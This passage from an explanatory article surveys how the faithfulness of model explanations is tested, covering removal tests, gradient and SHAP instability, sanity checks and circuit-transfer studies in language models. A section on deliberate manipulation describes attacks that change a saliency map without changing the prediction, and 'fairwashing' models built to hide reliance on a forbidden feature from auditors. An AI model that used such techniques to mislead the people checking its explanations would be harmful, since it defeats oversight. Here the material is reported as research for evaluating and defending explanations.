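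Huang and Chan correct this by rescaling the scores so that every explainer keeps the same expected share of words. Random scores then had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models tested. But on one of the models, they still beat three of the eight real explainers on comprehensiveness. The altered inputs are also still unnatural, because the test replaces the numbers that represent a word with zeros.

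*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper, includes the requirement in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effect of certain changes to the input, and the model must have been trained to handle inputs changed in that way. This avoids the problem for models built to meet the condition. If an existing model's training included no such inputs, none of its attributions could count as faithful under this definition, however well they predicted the model's behaviour.

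### Tests on cases with known answers

Researchers can also check the tests on data or models where they know the right explanation. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated series of 150 time points and placed a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random position in each. The two classes differed only in the pattern's strength or length. They trained two neural networks on each of eight datasets, nearly always to at least 90 percent accuracy, and explained the networks' decisions with three attribution methods.

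They then graded the attributions in two ways. One measured how well the high scores overlapped with the hidden pattern. The other removed time points, most important first in one run and least important first in another, and compared the drops in predicted probability. Attributions for the class with the stronger or longer pattern scored better on overlap in seven of the eight datasets, while those for the other class scored better on the removal test in six. The correlation between the two measures across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

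The overlap measure is also imperfect, because a network may use only part of a pattern. Baer and colleagues suspect that this happened with sudden shifts in level, where detecting the edge is enough. An attribution that marked only the edge would then be faithful but score badly on overlap. The results therefore show that the removal test is a poor guide to where the informative part of the data lies, but not that the test was wrong each time.

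Editing a model gives testers more control over its reasons for an answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited language models to obtain pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and counts how often a measure scores the faithful one higher, which would happen half the time by chance. For example, if a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because she is a singer, an explanation that mentions singing should score higher than one that gives another occupation.

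An explanation can also be more accurate about the size of a feature's effect than about its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP scores for features inside a language model by changing those features directly. In one set-up, the scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of each feature's effect and −0.054 with its direction. Agreement on size was higher when the researchers changed the features only at the last word fragment than when they changed them throughout the text.

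### Comparing faithfulness across conditions

These problems matter more when a tester compares faithfulness under two conditions, because the test may behave differently in each. Black squares may look stranger in one kind of image than in another. A retrained model may rely on fewer features, which raises the highest possible comprehensiveness score. An explainer may produce higher importance scores overall, so a soft test keeps more words.

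The tester should therefore settle the specification before seeing the results, including the replacement values, the amount to remove, the scoring rule and the averaging method. Otherwise the tester could easily report whichever version gave the preferred answer. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates explainers with two kinds of replacement because the scores depend on which kind is used, and a tester could plan to do the same.

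A fixed test still needs a control under each condition. The simplest control removes the same number of features at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blanking the heatmap's brightest patch lowers the predicted probability of a lesion by 0.50 at the usual radiation dose and by 0.30 at a lower dose, while blanking random patches lowers it by 0.25 and 0.05. The heatmap's advantage over chance is 0.25 at both doses, although the raw scores alone would suggest that the explanation had become less faithful. The raw score can also stay the same while the advantage shrinks. If the heatmap scored 0.40 at both doses while random patches scored 0.05 at the usual dose and 0.35 at the lower one, its advantage would fall from 0.35 to 0.05.

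The random patches should have the same shape as the ones they replace. Yeh and colleagues point out that removing scattered pixels loses little information, because the surrounding pixels still show what was there. A control made of scattered pixels would make almost any solid patch look important.

A control can also show when a test cannot distinguish between explanations. In the OR model at (1, 1), a randomly chosen input gets the same perfect sufficiency and worst possible comprehensiveness as the first input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a similar problem with classes that a model assigns by default. If a classifier labels a mammogram healthy whenever it finds no lesion, blanking part of a healthy scan may not change the output, in which case every heatmap for that scan would get the same score.

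Random controls don't correct for differences in the best possible score. On short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could reach:

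normalized score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

This often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of explainers within a model. Edin and colleagues recommend it even when comparing two copies of a model trained from different random seeds. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is practical only for very short texts. An approximate search took about a minute for a text with 100 features on a small language model, and about ten minutes for one with 512.

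## How can the explanation method itself make explanations shift?

A reported attribution can change a lot while the model's decision and the mechanism behind it barely change. The explainer may have measured a slope that varies sharply from point to point, drawn a different random sample, used a different baseline, or split credit differently among columns that carry the same information. An explainer can also fail by returning nearly the same explanation for two models that work differently.

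### Steep local slopes

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Take a model with one input:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The output is always within 0.01 of x, so a graph of f looks like a straight line. But the gradient is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. It falls from 11 at x = 0 to −9 at x = 0.00314, while the output rises by only 0.00314. A user relying on the gradient would conclude that raising x strongly raises the output at the first point and strongly lowers it at the second.

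Whether this gradient is unfaithful depends on the size of the change in the input, as with the function Yeh and colleagues constructed. If x rises from 0 to 0.0001, the output rises by almost exactly 11 times as much, as the gradient implies. If x rises from 0 to 0.1, the gradient implies a rise of 1.1, but the output rises by only 0.095.

A gradient map shows how a model's output would respond to an infinitesimal change in each pixel. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) argue in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that when a small change to an image transforms its gradient map, each map is still correct about its own image, and the fragility is in the network. They are right about what a gradient measures, but a doctor who reads a heatmap wants to know which tissue mattered, and the map can be wrong about that.

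SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. For f, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 narrows the gradient's range to between about −5 and 7. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the average is almost exactly 1 everywhere. The noise level therefore determines how large a change in the input the explanation describes, and a user has to know it to interpret the result.

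### Random sampling

LIME fits its simple model to random variations of the input and, according to *Green LIME* (2025), draws new ones on every run unless the user fixes the random seed. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, note that a feature's coefficient can differ in size or even in sign between two runs on the same input. Fixing the seed hides the problem without solving it, because LIME then repeats the same random draw even if that draw is unrepresentative.

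The variation is sometimes modest. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, dividing each image into the same regions every time. Agreement between the ten rankings of the most important regions averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Explanations can differ much more on tabular data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a loan applicant, Alice, whom a neural network confidently rejects. One run of SHAP gives the main reasons as her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. Another run, on the same network and application, gives three entirely different reasons: her savings, checking account and credit history.

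KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, has two sources of randomness. To estimate the effect of leaving out a feature, it replaces that feature's value with values from a sample of other people's records, called the background. It also tries only a random sample of the possible groups of features. Alice's dataset has 16 features and therefore 65,536 possible groups, and Hwang and colleagues' set-up tried at most 1,024 of them.

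Background sampling can change the order in which features are ranked. Suppose a model adds up its features, each with a weight of 1. A feature's Shapley value is its value minus its average in the background. If the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 100 records is typically off by about 0.1. Two features whose true Shapley values are 0.50 and 0.45 will come out in the wrong order in about 36 percent of runs. With 1,000 records, this falls to about 13 percent.

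The numerical errors here are small, but a reader who sees only the ranking gets a different top reason. Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where the leading features could change even when the distance between two sets of scores looked small. The scores still disagreed when the model was very confident in its decision.

They also compared the explainer's randomness with that of training, first varying the background data with the model fixed, then retraining the model with the background fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets (392 and 988 records), while the explainer generally caused more on the two large ones (about 45,000 each). More training data may make the model steadier, but it doesn't help an explainer that still samples only 100 records.

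### Baselines and duplicated features

Some explainers contain no randomness but still depend on a baseline, the input that stands for "nothing here". In the two-cue model, whose score is the larger of the cues a and b, the exact Shapley attributions for the input (1, 0.2) depend on the baseline as follows:

| Baseline | First cue | Second cue |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
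| (0, 1) | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The second cue's contribution is positive, zero or negative depending on the baseline. All three answers are correct, because each attribution accounts for the difference between this input's score and a different baseline's score. If an engineer changes the baseline between two runs, the explanations should differ even though the model has not changed.

Changing the baseline can also make an explainer look more reliable than it is. Hwang and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that replaces the sampled background with a few averaged clusters of records. Its results varied less from run to run but could differ sharply from those obtained with the full training data as the background. Someone who checked only consistency would have preferred this version without noticing that it explained predictions relative to a different baseline.

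Duplicated features create another choice. Suppose a table gives temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the model reads only the Celsius column, and today's temperature raises its output by 4. A form of SHAP that changes each column independently attributes 4 to Celsius and 0 to Fahrenheit. A form that keeps the columns consistent with each other attributes 2 to each, because either column reveals the temperature. The first attribution correctly shows which column the model reads, and the second correctly shows what information it uses.

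The two scores add up to 4 either way, so a tester could merge duplicates before comparing explanations. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* instead drops the duplicate's score and checks whether the remaining scores match an explanation made without the duplicate. The even split fails this check because dropping the duplicate's score leaves only 2 of the 4 units.

Duplicate features can affect the order of features more than the size of their scores. *MCIR* (2026) added copies of existing columns to simulated household energy data and tracked the scores of the four original features. Two methods' scores drifted by similar amounts, but one method's ranking changed more. With many copies, the correlation between that method's old and new rankings fell to about −0.3, so the order was more reversed than preserved.

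### Deliberate manipulation

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit steep slopes. They took 512 images that a network classified correctly and searched for slight changes that would alter the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. They tested three explainers: the plain gradient, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input) and DeepLIFT (which compares the network's internal activity on the input with that on a baseline). In one example, the network still classified the image as a truck, but the region the explanation marked as most important moved to a cloud above the truck.

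Randomly shifting every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels also changed the maps. The 1,000 most important pixels before and after the shift overlapped by less than 30 percent on average, for all three explainers. The maps looked more alike than one would expect from that overlap, because the noise mostly left their overall shape intact. Only the deliberate changes moved the highlighted area substantially.

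Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing what the new explanation would look like. For each of six explainers, they ran the attack on 100 randomly selected images, using the heatmap of a second image as the target. They adjusted each image over a few thousand small steps to reduce both the distance between its heatmap and the target and the change in the network's output. They could, for example, give a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

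Dombrowski and colleagues attribute these shifts to geometry. All the images that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient without changing the output. Many networks are built from functions with sharp corners, which make such bends common. When the researchers rounded off the corners before computing the explanation, they largely recovered the original heatmaps. However, the explanation then comes from a slightly different network than the one that made the decision.

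Later work altered the model instead of the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's behaviour on realistic data does not constrain its gradient in any direction in which the data never vary. For example, if the two temperature columns, c and h, are rescaled so that they are always equal, the models c and c + 100(h − c) give the same output for every real record, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (−99, 100). A dishonest developer could use this freedom to hide a model's reliance on a forbidden feature.

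Vascotto and colleagues describe a defence that keeps only the part of the gradient along directions in which the data vary. For both temperature models, that part is (0.5, 0.5).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) interprets manipulated heatmaps as evidence that several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well. This interpretation is too strong for gradients, because the attack preserves the output for one image but not how the output responds to further small changes, which is what a gradient describes. The original and manipulated heatmaps can each be the only correct gradient for their own image.

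### Medical images under noise and attack

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, a study led by the University of Genoa, tested ten explainers on eight networks and three sets of images (skin lesions, chest X-rays and retinal scans). Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues applied ordinary image damage by reducing the contrast, compressing the images as JPEGs or adding speckle. They also designed an attack that lowered the importance scores of the pixels that had originally been most important. It changed no pixel by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels and kept the predicted class the same.

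They compared heatmaps using several measures. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness. Spatial agreement, their own measure, first blurs each heatmap slightly so that maps highlighting neighbouring pixels still count as similar. Both measures equal 1 for identical maps. The table gives structural similarity first and spatial agreement second for one network, ResNet50, on skin lesions. The network's accuracy on undamaged images was 0.91. Grad-CAM++ is an explainer that draws a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers.

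| Change to the image | Accuracy | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.25 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.83 |
| Speckle | 0.73 | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.83 |
| Attack (100 images) | 0.91 | 0.29 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.62 |

Lower contrast gives the clearest evidence about natural damage, because accuracy hardly changed. The plain gradient's structural similarity still fell to 0.36, while Grad-CAM++'s stayed at 0.95. JPEG compression is harder to interpret because accuracy fell by 14 points. Many decisions must therefore have changed, and explanations of different decisions may well differ for good reason.

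Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad was the most robust explainer overall for this type of network. But its structural similarity scores were oddly constant, at 0.61 or 0.62 whether the image had lower contrast, JPEG damage, speckle or a deliberate attack. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so two runs on the same untouched image might differ almost as much. If so, its score mostly reflects that noise. Running it twice on unchanged images would show whether this is the case.

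Some heatmaps changed little under attack. On retinal scans, heatmaps from one explainer designed for transformer networks kept a structural similarity of at least 0.96 on all four transformers tested. But the study did not measure faithfulness.

### Explanations that stay the same when they should change

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from output to input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. A faithful heatmap should change substantially by the time all the layers are random.

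The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same heatmap throughout, as did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Both methods' heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

Other methods gave mixed results. After randomization, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. Multiplying the gradient by the input has a similar effect. If the pixels are (1, 0, 1) and the gradient is (p, q, r), the attribution is (p, 0, r), so a black background gets zero whatever the network has learned. A viewer may mistake the visible shape of the object for evidence of how the network made its decision.

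In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorize them. The network did no better than chance on new images, but some of its heatmaps still highlighted the object plausibly.

The choice of images affects these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to classify one or the other. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. When an image shows a single object on a plain background, there is little else for a heatmap to highlight. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against an explainer than it first seemed. Passing is also only weak evidence that an explainer works, because a heatmap can change with the weights and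 still be wrong.

Other interpretability methods can also give misleading results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

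The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with its weights randomized. Across 300 film-review sentences, some of the model's internal activity appeared to correlate with whether a sentence was positive. A correction for multiple tests should remove most of these correlations. But a small classifier trained on the same activity also predicted sentiment better than chance. A network with random weights can preserve information about which words were in a sentence, so the classifier could succeed even though the network had learned nothing about sentiment. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and reporting only effects that exceed those found in the copy.

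### Visual salience

A trained network's heatmap may also reflect what stands out in the image more than what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats, so it helped identify the animal. The watermark appeared on half of each in a second version and on none in a third.

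The networks in the first group relied on the watermark. Their score for separating cats from dogs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. If attributions reflected this reliance, they should have assigned much more importance to the watermark in those networks than in the others.

For all five explainers and all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence accounted for 45 to 67 percent of the variation in importance, depending on the explainer. Whether training had made the watermark informative or uninformative accounted for only 2 to 3 percent.

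This is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't reveal a learned shortcut, but weaker evidence that the heatmaps were unfaithful, because an uninformative feature can still affect a network's output. The networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 when most dogs and few cats had one. The watermark evidently affected their output, so some of the importance the heatmaps gave it was justified.

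In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, and trained new networks that were about as accurate as before. For two of the explainers, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered instead of raising it. Arithmetic can produce this reversal. Suppose a model's output is w times a pixel's brightness. For a fully bright pixel, the gradient times the input is w × 1 = w. Under the reversed code, the same model is w(1 − x) and the bright pixel has x = 0, so its attribution is −w × 0 = 0, even though the picture and the model's output are the same.

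### Separating explainer error from a real change

Testers can narrow down the cause of a shift with repeated runs on an identical input and a faithfulness test on both explanations.

To measure the noise floor, the tester runs the explainer repeatedly on the same model and input, changing only its random seed and keeping all other settings fixed, then averages the differences between all pairs of runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this for LIME with rank correlations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heatmaps of a mammogram at the usual dose and at a low dose differ by 0.40. If repeated runs at each dose also differ by about 0.35, the explainer's randomness could account for most of the shift. If they differ by only 0.05, something else must account for most of it. The tester should measure the noise floor at both doses because the explainer may be noisier on the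 grainier low-dose image.

A noise floor of zero doesn't rule out explainer error. The gradient of x + 0.01 sin(1000x), for example, is the same on every run. The tester also has to check each explanation against the model, using changes of the size that matter to the user. Suppose the user cares about changes of 0.1 in x. The gradients at x = 0 and x = 0.00314 imply output changes of 1.1 and −0.9, but the real changes are about 0.095 and 0.105. Both explanations fail, and the model responds in nearly the same way at both points, so the shift came from the explainer. If both explanations had passed, explainer error would have been an unlikely cause.

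Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, proposes a test that hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records how much the prediction and the explanation each change. An explainer scores well if the parts that most affect the prediction also most affect the explanation. The test can expose a heatmap that ignores important evidence, but it can also penalize a correct one. In the two-cue model at (1, 1), hiding the first cue leaves the score at 1, while the complete reason changes from "the first cue or the second" to "the second cue". The test would treat that correct change as a mismatch.

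## When does a different explanation mean a different mechanism?

Changing a model's input can show what affects a decision, but it can't show directly whether the model took the same internal steps under two conditions. Researchers can test this more directly with circuits, by replacing part of the computation while the model runs. Such experiments have found very different circuits that do the same job, and single tasks whose examples seem to depend on different mechanisms.

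### How researchers find a circuit

A modern language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. Circuit researchers treat these components as the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever a later component takes input from an earlier one. A circuit is a subset of these edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) counts 156 components and 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for this work.

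Suppose a researcher wants the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record what every component writes.
2. Run it on an altered sentence without the clue, for example with an unrelated name in place of the second "John", and record again.
3. Run the original sentence once more, but make one edge carry its value from the altered run. Researchers call this patching.
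4. If the output barely changes, prune the edge by leaving the altered value in place. Then test the next edge, and continue until only edges that matter are left.

ACDC, a widely used program, automates these steps. It prunes an edge when doing so changes the model's output probabilities by less than a set threshold, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. EAP-IG, a faster method, estimates each edge's effect from gradients, averages the estimates over many examples and keeps the top-ranked edges.

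When a model has more than one route to the same answer, the result of pruning can depend on the order of the tests. Take the two-cue model, whose score is the larger of its two cues, at the input (1, 1). If the researcher tests the first cue's edge first, removing it leaves the score at 1, so the researcher prunes it and must then keep the second cue's edge. Testing in the opposite order keeps the first cue's edge instead. The two resulting circuits share no edges, but both give the right score.

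To score a circuit's faithfulness, researchers keep its edges intact, give every other edge its value from the altered run, and compare the result with the full model. They may simply count correct answers, or they may use a formula such as:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the margin by which the model favours the right answer over a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every edge altered. If the margins are 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −1 with every edge altered, faithfulness is (3 − (−1)) ÷ (4 − (−1)) = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the circuit has the same margin as the full model, and scores can go above 1 or below 0. Researchers can also run the reverse test, altering only the circuit's edges to see whether the model then fails.

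### Many circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models copy rare words differently from common ones. The study used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. Four sets of prompts each drew words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words appeared in the models' training data. A fifth set mixed the bands in their natural proportions. The researchers ran ACDC on three fresh samples of each set for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

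The circuits looked specialized for word frequency. In the four larger models, prompts with rarer words produced larger circuits. In the largest model, the circuits kept 3.2 percent of all edges for the lowest frequency band and 2.5 percent for the highest. Circuits from the same band were also more alike than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, their Jaccard overlap (the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either) averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. This difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency, though, since two samples from the same band already gave very different circuits.

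Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by running each circuit on the other bands' prompts. In the largest model, circuits answered 88 percent of prompts correctly on their own band and 86 percent on the others. The gap was two or three points in every model. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five conditions kept only 14 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model, so that requirement was too strict. Repeated samples from one band gave similar results. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three circuits, but each circuit did about as well on the other samples' prompts as on its own.

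The researchers also took the model's internal state at the final word of one prompt and put it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94 percent of the time, and crossing bands made almost no difference. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. If it does, we can learn little from the swap about how the model produced it.

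Word frequency had one real effect inside the models. The prediction settled later for rare words (78 to 90 percent of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61 to 72 percent). The same circuit can therefore handle both kinds of word without processing them identically.

### Could the test have found a difference?

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue word, the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those seven, disabling attention heads impaired only copying and disabling MLP blocks impaired only recall from the table, so the researchers knew before looking for circuits that the two rules used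 different components.

The same procedure then separated the rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit for one rule answered only 58 percent of the other rule's prompts correctly, compared with 50 percent for choosing at random between the two rules' answers. This control shows that the test can detect a complete change of mechanism, but not that it would detect a partial change or two mechanisms competing inside an ordinary pretrained model.

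The smallest own-band advantage that the main experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The advantage it found was 0.016 to 0.029 and was statistically significant in every model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the patching method, because it disappeared when they replaced pruned values with zeros instead of values from an altered run. But with zeros, the three largest models could barely do the task, leaving little room for any advantage to appear. When they used average values instead, the advantage in those three models was about 0.05 to 0.07, larger than before, though no longer statistically significant. A small amount of real specialization therefore remains possible.

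Results were similar on a second task, where the models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, and only one of the five models showed a statistically reliable advantage for circuits on their own band. Rarer words didn't consistently produce larger circuits on this task, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

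### Scoring edges or whole components

The way researchers score a circuit can hide all of these differences. The strict method keeps only the edges the discovery program selected. A looser, more common method keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. For the edges found in all five conditions, the looser method raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest (from about 12 percent to about 97 percent).

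The selected edges stayed the same. The unselected edges supplied the computation that the circuit lacked, and they would do so for almost any circuit involving the same components. Two circuits scored this way can both look complete and interchangeable, even if neither contains the connections that the task needs. A faithfulness specification therefore has to include which of the two methods was used.

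### When variants of one task need different circuits

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the form of a task instead of the frequency of its words. They used four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, as in the Mary and John example; recalling which object is in which box (entity binding); addition; and continuing a repeated sequence. Across the four tasks, they wrote 32 variants that kept the underlying problem but changed its wording, complexity or type of item. For instance, one variant replaced "Mary and John" with "Person X and Person Y", and another asked about the eighth box in a list instead of the first.

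Rai and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well. For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5 percent of the model's edges, then scored the circuit on 200 new prompts. They compared variants in pairs that differed in only one respect.

A transfer counted as a failure if the imported circuit's faithfulness was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor. The researchers resampled the 200 test prompts twice, compared one circuit's scores on the two samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. They set the floor at the difference that only 5 percent of these comparisons exceeded. The median floor across variants was 0.056 on the faithfulness scale.

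| Task | Pairs | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing with a name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column, about 5 percent of the total, are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them compare names with letters, one pair in each model, and in all three each circuit failed on the other variant. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. Another pair involved two versions of the name task on Llama, and the remaining three involved questions about the eighth box.

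The seven failures are not equally convincing. On Qwen, the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, while the fourth box's own circuit scored 0.98. The shortfall of 0.059 only just exceeded the noise floor of 0.053, and that floor accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. The researchers found one circuit per variant for these comparisons, so they didn't measure how much the faithfulness scores would change if they repeated the search on different prompts. However, circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by 0.58, compared with 0.30 to 0.48 for the seven pairs. This makes it less likely that sampling alone explains the failures, though a low overlap doesn't show that two circuits work differently.

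Rai and colleagues also tried to detect mechanisms without the variant labels. They grouped examples by which edges mattered most for each one, then found a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs, at least 87 percent of examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent for random groups. In four of the seven cases, the groups' circuits clearly specialized, whereas random groups produced a visible split in two cases. For the other pairs, the method didn't consistently do better than random grouping.

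### Reading a transfer test

As with the explanations of the two-cue model, two circuits suggest a change of mechanism if each works only in its own condition, but not if both work in both conditions. One-way transfer, the most common result in Rai and colleagues' study, is harder to interpret. One mechanism may include the other, the two may partly overlap, or the discovery method may have done badly on one variant. On Qwen, for example, the circuit for the fifth box scored only 0.75 on its own questions, while the circuit for the third box scored 1.05 on them. The third-box circuit transfers easily because the score it has to match is low. The fifth-box circuit scored 0.77 on the third box's questions, well below the third-box circuit's 1.08, but this may only be because the fifth-box circuit is equally weak on both sets of questions.

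A transfer test can also miss a real difference if one circuit contains two mechanisms. In the two-cue model, a circuit that keeps both cues gives the right score at (1, 0.2) and at (0.2, 1), although a different cue sets the score each time. Rai and colleagues produced the same effect in Llama by mixing addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
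|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, and 98 percent of its edges came from at least one of the two separate circuits. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful across conditions because it combines different mechanisms. But with EAP, a cruder relative of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

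The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is slightly stronger than the transfer results support. Those results show that rare and common words don't need noticeably different circuits, but a model could have two ways of copying and use both for every frequency band. Other evidence in the study does point to a single mechanism. The edges found in all five conditions included most of the attention heads in a well-known copying mechanism, where one head marks each word with the word before it, and a later head uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

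Two circuits can share every component and still perform different computations, and some of these differences are too fine for either study's circuits to show. Bayat Makou and colleagues included or excluded each edge for the whole prompt rather than word by word, so two conditions could use the same edge at different words and still share a circuit. They also cite earlier work on the name task, where an attention head kept its general role but carried different signals under different sentence templates.

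Two circuits may also differ because they explain different things about the same run. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features made a model's next word likely and which made toxic content detectable in its internal state. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features that belonged only to the toxicity explanation lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing features that belonged only to the next-word explanation changed the word every time but barely changed the toxicity score. The two explanations describe different mechanisms, but they come from the same run, so the difference between them doesn't show that the mechanism changed between conditions. A tester comparing circuits should first check that both explain the same output.

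### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies seem to reach opposite conclusions, but they tested different changes with different methods.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Rai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | How common the words were | Wording, complexity or type of item |
| Largest model | 1.4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Discovery method | ACDC | EAP-IG |
| Circuit size | About 3 to 31 percent of edges, depending on the model | 5 percent of edges |
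| Score | Share of correct answers | Margin between right and wrong answers |
| Circuits per condition | Three | One |
| Sign of a different mechanism | Circuits do clearly better on their own band | Each circuit falls short on the other variant by more than the noise floor |

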